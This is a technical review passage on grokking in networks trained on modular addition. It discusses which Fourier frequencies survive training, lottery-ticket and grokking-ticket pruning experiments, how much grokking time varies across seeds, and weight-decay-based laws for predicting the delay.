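A strong initial signal might only correlate with whatever makes a frequency survive, so Ding and colleagues changed the signal directly. They enlarged or shrank a single frequency in an initial embedding, then trained the network as usual. The frequency survived in nearly 100% of runs when its signal was far stronger than the others, and rarely when it was far weaker. This is their best evidence that the initial signal affects the outcome, although the changes that made survival nearly certain were larger than the differences that arise by chance.

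A further test used embeddings with only two substantial frequencies and the rest set almost to zero. The stronger one always survived. The weaker one survived more often the closer it was in strength to the other, but sometimes the network dropped it and built up a frequency that had started near zero.

**Initial gradient.** Ding and colleagues also measured how each frequency's signal changed over the first few steps. Weight decay makes all the signals shrink at first, and those that shrink less are more likely to survive. They trained a linear classifier to separate survivors from the rest using signal and gradient at step 4, and it was right 83.8% of the time.

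The classifier's accuracy is probably less impressive than it sounds. If three to five of 29 frequencies survive in each network, always predicting that a frequency won't survive is right 83 to 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't say whether they balanced the surviving and non-surviving frequencies before training the classifier. If they didn't, its accuracy is no better than that of always predicting non-survival.

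More frequencies survived when the modulus was larger and when the embedding was longer, across lengths from 16 to 128. Fewer survived with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. Ding and colleagues compare the length of the embedding to an ecosystem's resources and weight decay to a constraint on them. The comparison fits the direction of these results but doesn't predict how many frequencies will survive.

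### Do the frequencies interact?

Ding and colleagues also looked at how the frequencies affect each other. They started from the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe populations of predators and prey, and treated each frequency's signal as a population. The equations contain a term for every pair of frequencies, so with 29 frequencies, each frequency's equation has 464 coefficients to fit. The fit was nearly perfect, but when they used the fitted equations to compute a trajectory, errors quickly accumulated.

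A linear version worked better:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij · x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of frequency i. The coefficient α_ij is positive if a strong frequency j helps frequency i grow and negative if it slows that growth. Each frequency has 30 coefficients, but a fitting method that sets as many of them as possible to zero still reproduced the trajectories reasonably well. The coefficients were positive for some pairs of frequencies and negative for others.

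Ding and colleagues fitted these equations to the signals of individual networks over the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay accounts for most of the change. Fitting them requires the trajectory one would like to predict, so they describe a run only after it has happened. Smooth curves are also easy to fit with 30 free coefficients each, so a good fit is weak evidence that two particular frequencies help or hinder each other.

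Experiments that removed frequencies from a trained network give more evidence about how the frequencies cooperate. With only one circle left, the network could not do the task. With two, the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

They then removed frequencies from the initial embedding and trained the network from there. When they kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an ordinary run, the network built up others from zero and ended with four. When they kept the two strongest, it solved the task with just those two and reached a low loss sooner than usual. When they kept two random frequencies, it struggled and ended with at least three.

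Ding and colleagues conclude that the initial embedding favours certain frequencies, but how well the paired frequencies complement each other could also explain their result. The two strongest survivors had already worked together in a trained network, so they are probably a good pair, while two random frequencies may be a poor one, like 1 and 2 in the example above.

### A race inside one neuron

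He and colleagues studied the other kind of network, in which the neurons receive one-hot inputs directly. Their standard experiment trains 512 ReLU neurons on the complete table for p = 23. After training, each neuron's input and output weights follow cosine waves of the same frequency k. The input weight for the number j is α cos(2πkj/p + φ), and the output weight for the answer j is β cos(2πkj/p + ψ). The magnitudes α and β set the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ set where they peak.

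The output phase is twice the input phase in every neuron, the doubling that Yip and colleagues found in transformers. He and colleagues call this phase alignment, and they measure the departure from it by the misalignment

D = 2φ − ψ,

counted around the circle. Before training, a neuron's random weights contain waves of all 11 frequencies, each with its own magnitudes and its own misalignment. The question is why a single one remains.

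Their theory replaces the ReLU with a quadratic activation, which squares the neuron's input. Their experiments support this simplification. A trained network still answered every pair correctly when they swapped its ReLU for a square or an absolute value, but accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, when they used the plain input or its cube. A trained network evidently depends on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike.

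The other essential assumption is that all the weights start very small. The logits are then close to zero, so the network gives each of the 23 answers nearly the same probability. A neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through these probabilities, so as long as they stay nearly equal, each neuron changes as if the others weren't there. Training on the whole table also separates the frequencies within each neuron, because waves of different frequencies cancel when summed over all the pairs. The network thus splits into 512 × 11 = 5,632 independent pieces, one for each frequency in each neuron.

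Each piece follows three equations:

- dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D
- dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D
- dD/dt ≈ −p · (4β + α²/β) · sin D

Squaring an input wave with phase φ produces a wave with phase 2φ, and the gradient pushes the output weights towards that wave. If the output phase already equals 2φ, the whole push makes the output wave larger. Otherwise, part of the push changes the wave's phase instead. If D is the misalignment between the output phase and 2φ, growth is proportional to cos D and turning to sin D. Turning reduces the misalignment, which speeds up growth, and larger magnitudes speed up both. When D exceeds 90°, cos D is negative, and the magnitudes shrink until the phases have turned enough to bring D below 90°.

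Two errors in the paper can confuse readers who use these equations. The main text defines the misalignment that decides the race as the larger of D and 2π − D, but the proof uses the smaller. The result makes sense only with the smaller, because the larger would give an almost perfect alignment of D = 0.1 a misalignment of 6.18. The main text also prints a minus sign between 4β and α²/β. The derivation in the appendix gives the plus sign used here, and the rest of the proof depends on it because the product α²β sin D stays constant over time only with that sign.

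By Corollary 6.1, if all the frequencies in a neuron start with the same magnitude κ and random phases, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment stays ahead of the others throughout. With a probability that approaches 1 as p grows, it becomes much larger than the others within a time of order (log p)/(pκ). He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, borrowing the name from work on subnetworks found by pruning.

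### Two frequencies side by side

Integrating the equations for two frequencies shows how they compete. Both start at magnitude κ, but the initial misalignment is 15° for frequency A and 90° for frequency B. Time is in units of 1/(pκ), and size is β divided by its starting value.

| Time | Size of A | Misalignment of A | Size of B | Misalignment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15° | 1.00 | 90° |
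| 0.2 | 1.31 | 4.6° | 1.11 | 39° |
| 0.4 | 2.29 | 0.7° | 1.54 | 10° |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0.1° | 2.06 | 3.7° |
| 0.6 | 19.1 | under 0.1° | 3.32 | 0.8° |

B's phases take time to line up. By the time they have, A is already growing much faster, because the growth rate rises with the square of the size. In these equations, A becomes infinite at time 0.626, when B has grown only fourfold. Real weights stay finite because the approximation fails once the logits are no longer small.

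The leading frequencies are usually more closely matched than in this example. With 11 frequencies and random phases, the smallest misalignment averages 15° and the second smallest 30°. In the equations, a frequency that starts at 30° becomes infinite at time 0.635, barely later than A, and A must grow about 55-fold before it is twice as large as that frequency. One frequency therefore takes over cleanly only if the initial weights are small enough to allow that much growth.

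Starting magnitude matters too, but the corollary excludes its effect by assuming equal magnitudes. If both of a frequency's magnitudes start 20% larger, it develops 20% faster, which is enough for B, at 90°, to draw level with A. A frequency starting at 120° would need magnitudes about 44% larger. Differences this large are common, because the magnitude of a single wave in ordinary random weights typically varies by about half its average. Badly misaligned frequencies probably lose because of their phases, with magnitude often deciding among the rest. In their experiments, He and colleagues find that the winner usually combines a comparatively large initial magnitude with a small misalignment, but their theorem covers only the misalignment.

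### Outside the idealized setting

The proof covers plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, with a quadratic activation, very small initial weights, the complete table and no weight decay. Its guarantee that the pieces stay separate holds only while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size. He and colleagues report that the quadratic activation often makes training unstable in practice, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest.

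The proven result for ReLU neurons is weaker. If a neuron already has a single frequency k, the gradient reinforces it but also pushes small amounts into multiples of k. The push into the r-th multiple shrinks roughly with the square of r. In the output weights, for instance, the push towards 2k is a fifth as strong as the push towards k. An experiment that started each neuron with one frequency showed the same pattern after 30,000 steps, with small traces at 3k and 5k in the input weights and at 2k and 3k in the output weights. The printed proposition says that only odd multiples appear in the output weights, but the experiment and the calculation in the appendix both show this for the input weights instead. None of this proves that the same rule determines which of 11 competing frequencies a ReLU neuron settles on, although the trained ReLU networks do end up with one frequency per neuron.

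Holding out part of the table disturbs the competition between frequencies. When He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2, all the frequencies in a neuron kept growing at different speeds during memorization. After 2,200 steps, each neuron had one dominant frequency and noise at the others, which He and colleagues call a perturbed Fourier solution. The network answered all the training pairs correctly and about 70% of the held-out ones, but its held-out accuracy comes almost entirely from symmetry. The network adds its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish (a, b) from (b, a), and the training set contains the mirror image of about 72% of the held-out pairs. The network failed on all the held-out pairs without a mirror image in the training set.

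Up to about step 10,000, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the rest. The network generalized as this noise disappeared, and the test loss dropped sharply. A slow cleanup followed. In this setting, the initial weights give one frequency the lead, and weight decay eliminates its competitors. He et al. show this for one training setup and do not test whether the corollary's rule still picks the right frequency when a quarter of the table is missing.

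### From single neurons to the whole network

Even a perfect theory of the race between frequencies inside a neuron would not explain why runs differ in their sets of frequencies. In the network of He and colleagues, each of the 512 neurons has its own race, and for a prime modulus each of the 11 frequencies is equally likely to win it. About 47 neurons should end up with each frequency, and the chance that any frequency has no neuron is less than one in 10²⁰. So every seed gives all 11 frequencies and changes only which neuron has which. This explains well why networks with one-hot inputs learn all the frequencies.

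Independent races in each neuron can't fully explain which frequencies networks with embeddings settle on. The 512 neurons in the main transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five of 56 frequencies. Independent races would almost never produce so few, so the neurons must influence each other.

Neurons most likely influence each other's frequencies through the embedding. With one-hot inputs, each neuron has its own weight for every number, so it can learn any frequency without affecting the others. With an embedding, all neurons take the same learned vectors as input. When one frequency grows in those vectors, it becomes a stronger input to every neuron, so a small early lead could spread through the whole network. Neurons in a second hidden layer also share their inputs, which may be why extra depth reduces the number of frequencies too. This explanation fits the findings, but none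 of the three studies tests it.

If it is right, a prediction would have to start from the embedding, as Ding and colleagues do, and also account for how well each neuron's phases line up with each frequency. The 50 runs from each fixed embedding suggest that this alignment matters, since only the other weights and the data split could have made their outcomes differ. Ranking the frequencies individually would still not be enough. If the strongest frequency in the embedding is 1 and the next strongest is 2, adding 2 helps very little, and a weaker frequency such as 8 would lower the loss far more.

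## Does the initialization contain a subnetwork that groks quickly?

A random initialization may already contain a small group of weights that would generalize quickly without the rest of the network. Researchers have extracted such groups from networks that had already grokked, and when reset to their initial values, these weights grokked about five times faster than the whole network. But choosing which weights to keep took a full training run, so the choice contains information about the finished solution. Nobody seems to have found a fast subnetwork from the initial weights alone.

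### The lottery-ticket hypothesis

Pruning a trained network means setting some of its weights to zero. It can often remove more than 90% of the weights without harming accuracy, but the small networks that remain are hard to train from scratch. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) found that this difficulty largely disappears if the remaining weights are reset to their initial values from the original network. They hypothesized that a dense, randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork that, trained alone, matches the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket.

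A mask records which weights to keep, as a 1 or a 0 for each. Suppose a network with initial weights θ₀ reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with accuracy a. The hypothesis says that some mask m keeps only a small share of the weights and lets the network m ⊙ θ₀ (the initial weights with the deleted ones at zero) reach its lowest loss at a step j′ ≤ j with accuracy a′ ≥ a. To find a mask, Frankle and Carbin:

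1. initialize a network at random and save its weights
2. train it
3. delete a chosen percentage of the weights, starting with those closest to zero
4. rewind the remaining weights to their saved values and train again, keeping the deleted weights at zero

Repeating the cycle and deleting some weights each time finds smaller tickets than a single round does.

In a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, a subnetwork, or ticket, with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. To see whether the initial values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random weights. The original ticket learned 2.51 times faster than these copies, so the mask could not account for the whole advantage. But in two small image networks, moderately pruned copies with new weights kept or improved their accuracy, which suggests that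 the mask alone helped there.

Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but do not test, that ordinary training seeks out and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. The lottery ticket hypothesis itself is only that such a subset exists. Even if every network contains a subnetwork that groks quickly, that would not explain when the full network groks unless training the full network uses that subnetwork.

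### A mask is not a frequency

For He and colleagues, a "lottery ticket" is the frequency that comes to dominate a single neuron. Each of the neuron's input weights contributes to every frequency, so deleting individual weights does not select one. In their idealized setting, the dominant frequency can be predicted from the initial weights, whereas Frankle and Carbin's procedure identifies a ticket only by training. The two claims also concern different outcomes, so either could be true without the other. A frequency's head start affects which solution a network reaches, while a winning ticket is defined by its training speed and accuracy.

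### Grokking tickets

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo applied the pruning procedure to networks that grok in *Grokking Tickets* (2023). Their main task was addition mod 67, with 40% of the addition table used for training. They used a perceptron that adds two 500-dimensional embeddings and feeds the sum to 48 neurons, and a one-layer transformer with one attention head. They trained both with a weight decay of 1. After 30,000 epochs, when the networks had generalized, they deleted the 60% of weights closest to zero, rewound the rest and trained again with the same settings.

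Averaged over three seeds, the full perceptron took more than 25,000 epochs to generalize and the ticket took about 5,000. Tickets also shortened the delay in the transformer and in a handwritten-digit classifier that was made to grok by using only 1,000 training images and initial weights eight times the usual size. Using tickets doesn't save computation, because finding one takes longer than letting the full network grok.

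The perceptron's tickets generalized faster than the full network over a wide range of pruning rates, including 10, 30 and 70%, and were fastest at 70%. At 90% they did not generalize. The transformer was more sensitive to the pruning rate, and its tickets generalized completely only at suitable rates.

Minegishi and colleagues made tickets from the perceptron using masks taken at epochs 2,000, 10,000, 16,000 and 28,000, of which only the last came after generalization. All four tickets learned the training pairs equally well, but later masks gave higher test accuracy. In the transformer, a mask from epoch 10,000, which they place before generalization, worked nearly as well as masks from epochs 16,000 and 28,000. The useful structure therefore seems to build up during the delay, before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues found the same when they tracked the key frequencies.

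### Are tickets fast because their weights are small?

Some explanations attribute the delay to the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. On this view, a network starts with weights that are too large and generalizes once weight decay has shrunk them enough. A ticket has fewer weights, so it starts with a smaller norm, and this alone might explain why it groks quickly.

The size of the effect depends on which norm is used. The L1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the mask ignored the size of the initial weights, deleting 60% of them would leave about 40% of the L1 norm and 63% of the L2 norm. Minegishi and colleagues therefore built two comparison networks for each ticket, keeping all the initial weights but shrinking them by a common factor to match the ticket's L1 norm in one network and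 its L2 norm in the other.

The ticket generalized faster than both, in the perceptron and in the transformer. Networks with the same initial norm, data and weight decay can have very different delays, so the norm cannot be the whole explanation. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) lists this result as evidence that the norm is not sufficient. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a separate norm-matched control with a sample of 30, and concludes that the immediate signal before generalization is a drop in the entropy of the network's internal representations, not growth of the norm.

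In their control, Minegishi and colleagues matched only the norm of the whole network. They pruned with one cutoff for all layers, which can thin out some layers much more than others, whereas the comparison networks shrink every layer alike. Part of the ticket's advantage could therefore come from a better balance between layers, and matching the norm layer by layer would test this. The researchers also found that norm and generalization were clearly related in their ordinary runs, so their result limits the role of the norm but does not rule it out.

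Minegishi and colleagues then trained tickets without weight decay. A perceptron ticket with 81% of its weights deleted generalized almost as it did with weight decay. They infer that weight decay helps the network find a good subnetwork and is unnecessary afterwards. The transformer results support this less well. None of the transformer tickets generalized fully without weight decay, and those with 50% or less of their weights deleted stayed at chance accuracy.

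### Are tickets fast because they are sparse?

A network with fewer weights might also generalize sooner simply because it has less room to memorize. Minegishi and colleagues tested this with random masks and with three methods that choose a mask before training. SNIP and GraSP score each weight using gradients of the training loss, and SynFlow uses only the sizes of the weights. All three did worse than the full network, and in some cases worse than random pruning, so having fewer weights is not enough to make a network generalize sooner.

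But sparsity can speed up grokking if it isn't fixed. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained transformers on modular addition with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each input to some of several groups of neurons. These networks reached 99% test accuracy after about 8,700 epochs, compared with about 24,000 for ordinary ones. All 20 seeds grokked within 40,000 epochs, compared with 12 of 20 for ordinary networks. A version with a single group, and so no routing, was no faster. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave a comparable speedup, and neither method needs a ticket. Fixed random masks likely differ because they remove the same weights for good, while routing and dropout leave out different parts of the network at different times, so every weight remains available.

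### Sparse and dense subnetworks in an ordinary run

Pruning experiments train a subnetwork by itself, so they give little evidence about whether that subnetwork was active while the full network trained. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, tracked a subnetwork through an ordinary training run of the full network on sparse parity, a task in which the network receives a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output the product of three of them without being told which three. Their network had 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained on 1,000 examples.

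Merrill and colleagues counted the neurons in use by deleting them in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. The number of remaining neurons fell by orders of magnitude when the network generalized. Across five seeds, the final subnetworks had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons. A parity network can use eight neurons, one for each combination of three signs, and Merrill and colleagues constructed another that needs only six. They speculate that the trained networks implement variants of these two designs. A four-neuron solution also exists, but training never found it.

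Merrill and colleagues then went back through each run and compared the neurons of the final subnetwork with the rest and with a random group of the same size. The three groups had similar average norms until shortly before generalization, when the norm of the final subnetwork started to grow rapidly while the other neurons slowly shrank. At the transition, the small subnetwork alone began to reproduce the full network's predictions, and the rest of the network got worse at doing so. They describe this as competition between a sparse subnetwork that generalizes and a dense one that does not.

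This is a reason to distrust the total norm as a summary, because it can fall while the weights that matter grow. It also gives little support to the idea that the winning neurons could have been identified at the start. They had no advantage in size, although they might have had one in direction, such as how their initial weights pointed on the three relevant inputs. Merrill and colleagues neither rewound these neurons and trained them alone nor manipulated the norms, so they are inferring the causal role of norm growth from the timing.

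The dense network does more than memorize before it groks. When Merrill and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the addition table, test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs (a, b) for which (b, a) was in the training set. On division, where swapping the inputs changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was close to zero. The perceptron of He and colleagues treats (a, b) and (b, a) identically by design, but a transformer can give them different outputs, so it must have learned the symmetry.

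The training method affects how sparse the final subnetwork is. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) pruned transformers with 4,096 neurons that had learned addition mod 31 and recorded how many neurons they needed to keep 95% test accuracy. Over five seeds, networks trained with the standard learning rule needed 140 neurons on average, and those trained with a rule that spreads the computation more evenly needed 462. The networks' accuracies differed before pruning, which distorts the comparison somewhat, but the ranges across seeds do not overlap.

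Those counts came from a greedy search that deleted one neuron at a time. Pruning by the size of the output weights kept 258 and 1,120 neurons, because size is a poor guide to importance when neurons are nearly the same size. Grokking tickets are also chosen by size, but the size of individual weights, so they may keep many weights that the network doesn't need.

### What the mask brings from the trained network

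In one sense a fast subnetwork exists before training, since a rewound ticket consists entirely of initial weights. The question is whether the particular values of those weights matter. The mask may select initial values that happen to be favourable, in which case the seed partly determines how fast a network can grok. Or the mask may supply a structure that would help almost any initial values, in which case almost every initialization contains a fast subnetwork and tickets don't explain why one seed groks before another.

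The embedding in the perceptron of Minegishi and colleagues has 67 × 500 = 33,500 weights, and the mask stores one yes-or-no choice for each. Writing down the answers to all 4,489 sums takes only about 27,000 such choices, so the mask is large enough to store the whole addition table, though it presumably stores something much simpler.

The masks contain recognizable traces of the solution. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2025), a revised version of their paper, Minegishi and colleagues plot the masks beside the trained weights. Both have periodic patterns, while masks produced by random pruning, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow do not.

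It is easy to see how the pattern gets there. Suppose that one column of the trained embedding, which holds one weight for each number, is a cosine wave of frequency 1 with its peak at 0. Keeping the largest 40% of its weights keeps the numbers within 36° of the peak or the trough, which are 61 to 66, 0 to 6 and 27 to 40. After rewinding, the weights are random again, but the column can respond only to numbers in these two arcs. The mask has already told the network which numbers belong together, something the full network had to discover from the table. (In a real network the pattern is less tidy, since columns can mix frequencies.)

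### Can anyone find the ticket first?

SynFlow and random pruning, the only methods in these experiments that use just the initialization, did not find a fast ticket. SNIP and GraSP also failed, even with access to the training data. These four failures don't show that every method would fail, especially since SynFlow, SNIP and GraSP were not designed for grokking.

Some algorithms find good masks without changing any weights. Edge-popup, which Minegishi and colleagues describe in their revised paper, gives every weight a random score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the training loss. Although the selected weights were there from the start, the algorithm still learns from the training examples and stores what it learns in the mask. Zhou and colleagues (2019) had earlier found that some subnetworks beat chance with no weight training,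 and *exploring the lottery ticket hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that finding such a subnetwork is equivalent to learning a mask of zeros and ones.

What a late mask contributes is also an open question outside arithmetic. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* calls the principles behind the standard pruning algorithm elusive and asks what useful information a mask from the end of training gives a rewound network. The version of the algorithm it describes rewinds the weights to an early point in training rather than to initialization, which further weakens the claim about initialization.

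*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) calculates, before training, the subspace in which the network's solution will lie. This is a set of directions rather than a list of weights to keep. Starting the network in this subspace, with nothing else changed, reduced the median grokking step from 64,050 to 150, and the delay was shorter the closer the network started to it. This is good evidence that the starting point can control the delay. But because the experiment places the network in the subspace, it doesn't show that an ordinary random initialization contains a part that already lies there.

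### Would a ticket help another seed?

Giving the same mask new random weights would separate the two possibilities. Frankle and Carbin ran this control on image networks, and their results favour the first possibility, that the initial values matter. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, also start from the finding that masks do not carry over to other initializations. They suspect this is because a mask fits the neuron order of the network it came from. Neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so the fifth neuron in one network may play the same role as the twelfth in another. When they rearranged the mask to match the second network's neuron order, accuracy improved considerably on three image datasets.

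No one seems to have published a test of this kind for grokking tickets, and the image results may not carry over. Networks that learn modular addition differ in their frequencies as well as in the order of their neurons, so rearranging the neurons cannot make a mask for frequencies 14 and 35 fit a network that favours 2 and 9. But a periodic mask might impose its own frequencies on any initial weights. A ticket from one seed would then help another, and the second network would end up with the frequencies of the first.

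It is also uncertain whether a ticket fixes the algorithm or only how quickly the network groks. In the perceptron, the architecture largely determines the algorithm before training, because a network that adds its embeddings must compute from their sum, as the pizza algorithm does. The mask could still affect which frequencies the network uses, and its periodic pattern makes it likely that a ticket relearns the frequencies of the network it came from. In the transformer, attention leaves more room for different algorithms, and the final weights give only weak evidence about which one a ticket learns. Tickets and full networks ended with similar L2 norms but different L1 norms, so their weights differ, though they could still carry out the same algorithm.

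## How much does grokking time vary between runs, and why?

When nearly every seed generalizes well before the training budget runs out, changing the seed typically shifts grokking time by 5 to 25%. Near the settings where networks no longer grok, the spread is much wider, and the seed can determine whether a run generalizes within the budget at all. Weight decay, learning rate and the amount of training data have much larger effects. A simple calculation about shrinking weights explains part of those effects, but less of the difference between seeds.

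### Measured spreads

Researchers usually measure variation in grokking time by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the grokking times divided by their mean. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* gives the most systematic estimate. Its main experiment used one seed for each of 384 settings of a perceptron with two hidden layers, and a follow-up used five seeds for each of ten of those settings. The median coefficient of variation across the ten was 8%, so if a setting takes 10,000 steps on average, about two thirds of seeds should grok between 9,200 and 10,800 steps.

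The maximum is less clear. The text gives it as 18%, for a setting with a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, near the boundary where grokking becomes unreliable. But the table of the ten settings omits that one and includes another with a mean of 350 steps and a standard deviation of 238, or 68% of the mean. Only four of the five seeds in that setting grokked.

Some of the smaller spreads partly reflect rounding, because the times look like multiples of 100 steps. One setting has a mean of 420 steps and a standard deviation of 45, which is what results if four seeds pass the threshold at step 400 and one at step 500. Slow settings are more informative. One had a mean of 11,060 steps and a standard deviation of 1,503, or 13.6% of the mean.

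The study also attributes only 1 to 2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time to initialization. That share depends on what else varies, and it is small here because the total variance is very large. Some settings in the sweep generalize within a few hundred steps, while others need more than 100,000. At a fixed setting, the seed accounts for all of the variance.

Other studies find wider spreads. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20% variation between runs at its main setting. The table also includes two figures converted from other statistics by assuming that grokking times follow a bell curve.

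| Source | Network and task | Runs | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* | Perceptron, addition mod 59, weight norm held fixed | 16 seeds per setting | Roughly 5 to 9%, from confidence intervals |
| *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* | Perceptron, addition mod 113 and division mod 97 | 5 seeds at each of 10 settings | Median 8%, highest 68% |
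| Truong and colleagues | Transformer and perceptron, addition and multiplication mod 97 | 10 runs at one setting | About 20% |
| Ootani | Tiny transformer, addition mod 10 | 10 seeds | Roughly 25%, from a range of epochs 320 to 760 |

### Why the measurements disagree

Studies differ in what the seed changes. Ootani's seeds changed only the batch order and the data split, but in a table with only 100 entries, swapping a few training examples can matter a lot. The ten runs of Truong and colleagues are three transformers on addition, four perceptrons on addition and three transformers on multiplication. If their 20% figure covers all ten, it includes differences between architectures and tasks as well as chance.

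Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs. For five normally distributed samples, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a measured 8% is compatible with a true value from 5% to 23%. Success counts are similarly uncertain. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* notes that when 10 of 10 seeds show an effect, the 95% interval for the true share still reaches down to 69%.

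Studies also differ in how they summarize results across seeds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% validation accuracy and reports the shortest delay among ten seeds. This suits its goal of finding the smallest model in which every seed groks with a delay, but the shortest delay is not typical, and it tends to shrink as the number of seeds grows.

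Distance from the boundary probably matters most. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* trained a perceptron with four hidden layers to tell whether two numbers from 0 to 47 are both even or both odd. Every run used the same training examples and processed all of them at each step, so only the initial weights differed. After 10,000 epochs, when training ended, 177 of 1,000 seeds had a test accuracy of at least 95%. A coefficient of variation computed from those 177 would describe only the runs fast enough to reach that accuracy by then.

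### How the settings change grokking time

The sweep in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* produced 297 runs that grokked within 150,000 steps. A power law fitted to them gives

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64),

where T is grokking time, H the width of the network, D the training fraction, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. All four exponents are negative, so raising any of these settings makes grokking faster:

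| Setting | Values in the sweep | Speed-up from doubling it | Speed-up from lowest to highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training fraction | 0.3 to 0.97 | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5 times |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

Over the ranges in the sweep, weight decay affects grokking time nearly as much as the amount of training data does. The study concludes that data has the largest effect, and doubling the data does change grokking time more than doubling weight decay. But a training fraction of 0.3 can be doubled only once, because it cannot exceed 1.

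The formula explains 73% of the variance in log grokking time. Adding the task and the interactions between settings raises this to 82%. For example, weight decay matters less when the network trains on more of the table. The study also left out all runs at one value of one setting, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing runs. Depending on the setting, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and the worst tenth were wrong by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4. If the formula predicts 10,000 steps, about half of runs will grok between about 6,700 and 15,000 steps. Changing the seed typically changes grokking time by only about 8%, so most of this error comes from the formula.

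The fit also leaves out the 59 completed runs that had not grokked by the end. Most settings with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked, while fewer than 60% of those at 0.1 did. The missing runs are therefore mostly slow ones at low weight decay, and leaving them out makes grokking at low weight decay look faster than it is and pulls the exponent towards zero.

### The simplest delay law

AdamW's weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, separately from the update that lowers the loss. Suppose that, once the network has memorized its training data, the gradients are so small that nothing else moves the weights. After t steps, the weight norm has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^t of its starting value, or about e^(−ηλt). If the network generalizes once the norm has fallen by a factor r, then

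delay = ln(r) / (ηλ).

With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and r = 4, the delay is 1.386/0.001, or about 1,390 steps. Halving the weight decay doubles the delay. The factor r matters less because the delay depends on its logarithm, so doubling r to 8 lengthens the delay only to about 2,080 steps.

The law predicts an exponent of −1 for both learning rate and weight decay, but the sweep found −0.50 for learning rate and −0.64 for weight decay. Truong and colleagues found exponents much closer to the law in one-layer transformers, −1.02 for learning rate and −1.26 for weight decay. The missing slow runs could explain part of the gap. The sweep also fits total grokking time, including memorization, while the law covers only the delay after memorization.

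### The calibrated law

Truong and colleagues turned this idea into a formula that predicts particular runs. They treat grokking as a first-passage problem, which means asking when a changing quantity first crosses a threshold. The quantity is V, the square of the weight norm, and the formula is

T_grok − T_mem ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

T_mem is the step at which training accuracy reaches 99%, and V_mem is the value of V at that step. V* is the value of V when held-out accuracy passes 50%. The 2 appears because V is the squared norm, which shrinks at twice the rate of the norm itself. κ corrects for AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent size. Even tiny gradients therefore keep pushing the weights by a nearly constant amount, which offsets part of the shrinkage.

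Their main setting is a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. V_mem is about 11,800, V* is 2,501 and κ is 0.252, so the norm has to shrink by a factor of 2.2. This would take about 780 steps without the κ correction and about 3,080 with it. The networks memorized near step 200 and grokked near step 3,000, a delay of about 2,800 steps.

κ and V* come from runs at this setting, so agreement here is expected. A stronger test is whether the same two constants work at other settings. In 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays, the predictions were off by 17.7% on average, although the delays differed by a factor of 41. Adding perceptrons raised the average error to 18.0% over 34 runs, and adding other moduli raised it to 23.3% over 46 runs.

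Much of this success comes from the factor 1/(ηλ). Scaling the 3,000 steps at the main setting by 1/(ηλ) alone, without using any norms, gives an average error of about 23% over the same nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Measuring V_mem therefore improves the prediction only moderately, and the prediction then has to wait until the network has memorized its data.

The law is least accurate for small moduli, with an average error of 46% for p = 67 and 70% for p = 53. Truong and colleagues attribute this to V*, which was only 1,203 for p = 53. That explains part of the error. Using that value would raise the predicted delay for p = 53 from about 2,100 to about 3,600 steps, but the median run grokked at step 8,100.

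### Where the seed enters the law

Runs with identical settings share η and λ, so the seed can affect the delay only through V_mem, V* and κ. At the main setting of Truong and colleagues, raising V_mem by 10% lengthens the delay by about 6%, and lowering V* by 10% lengthens it by about 7%. Lowering κ by 10% lengthens it by 11%, because κ is outside the logarithm.

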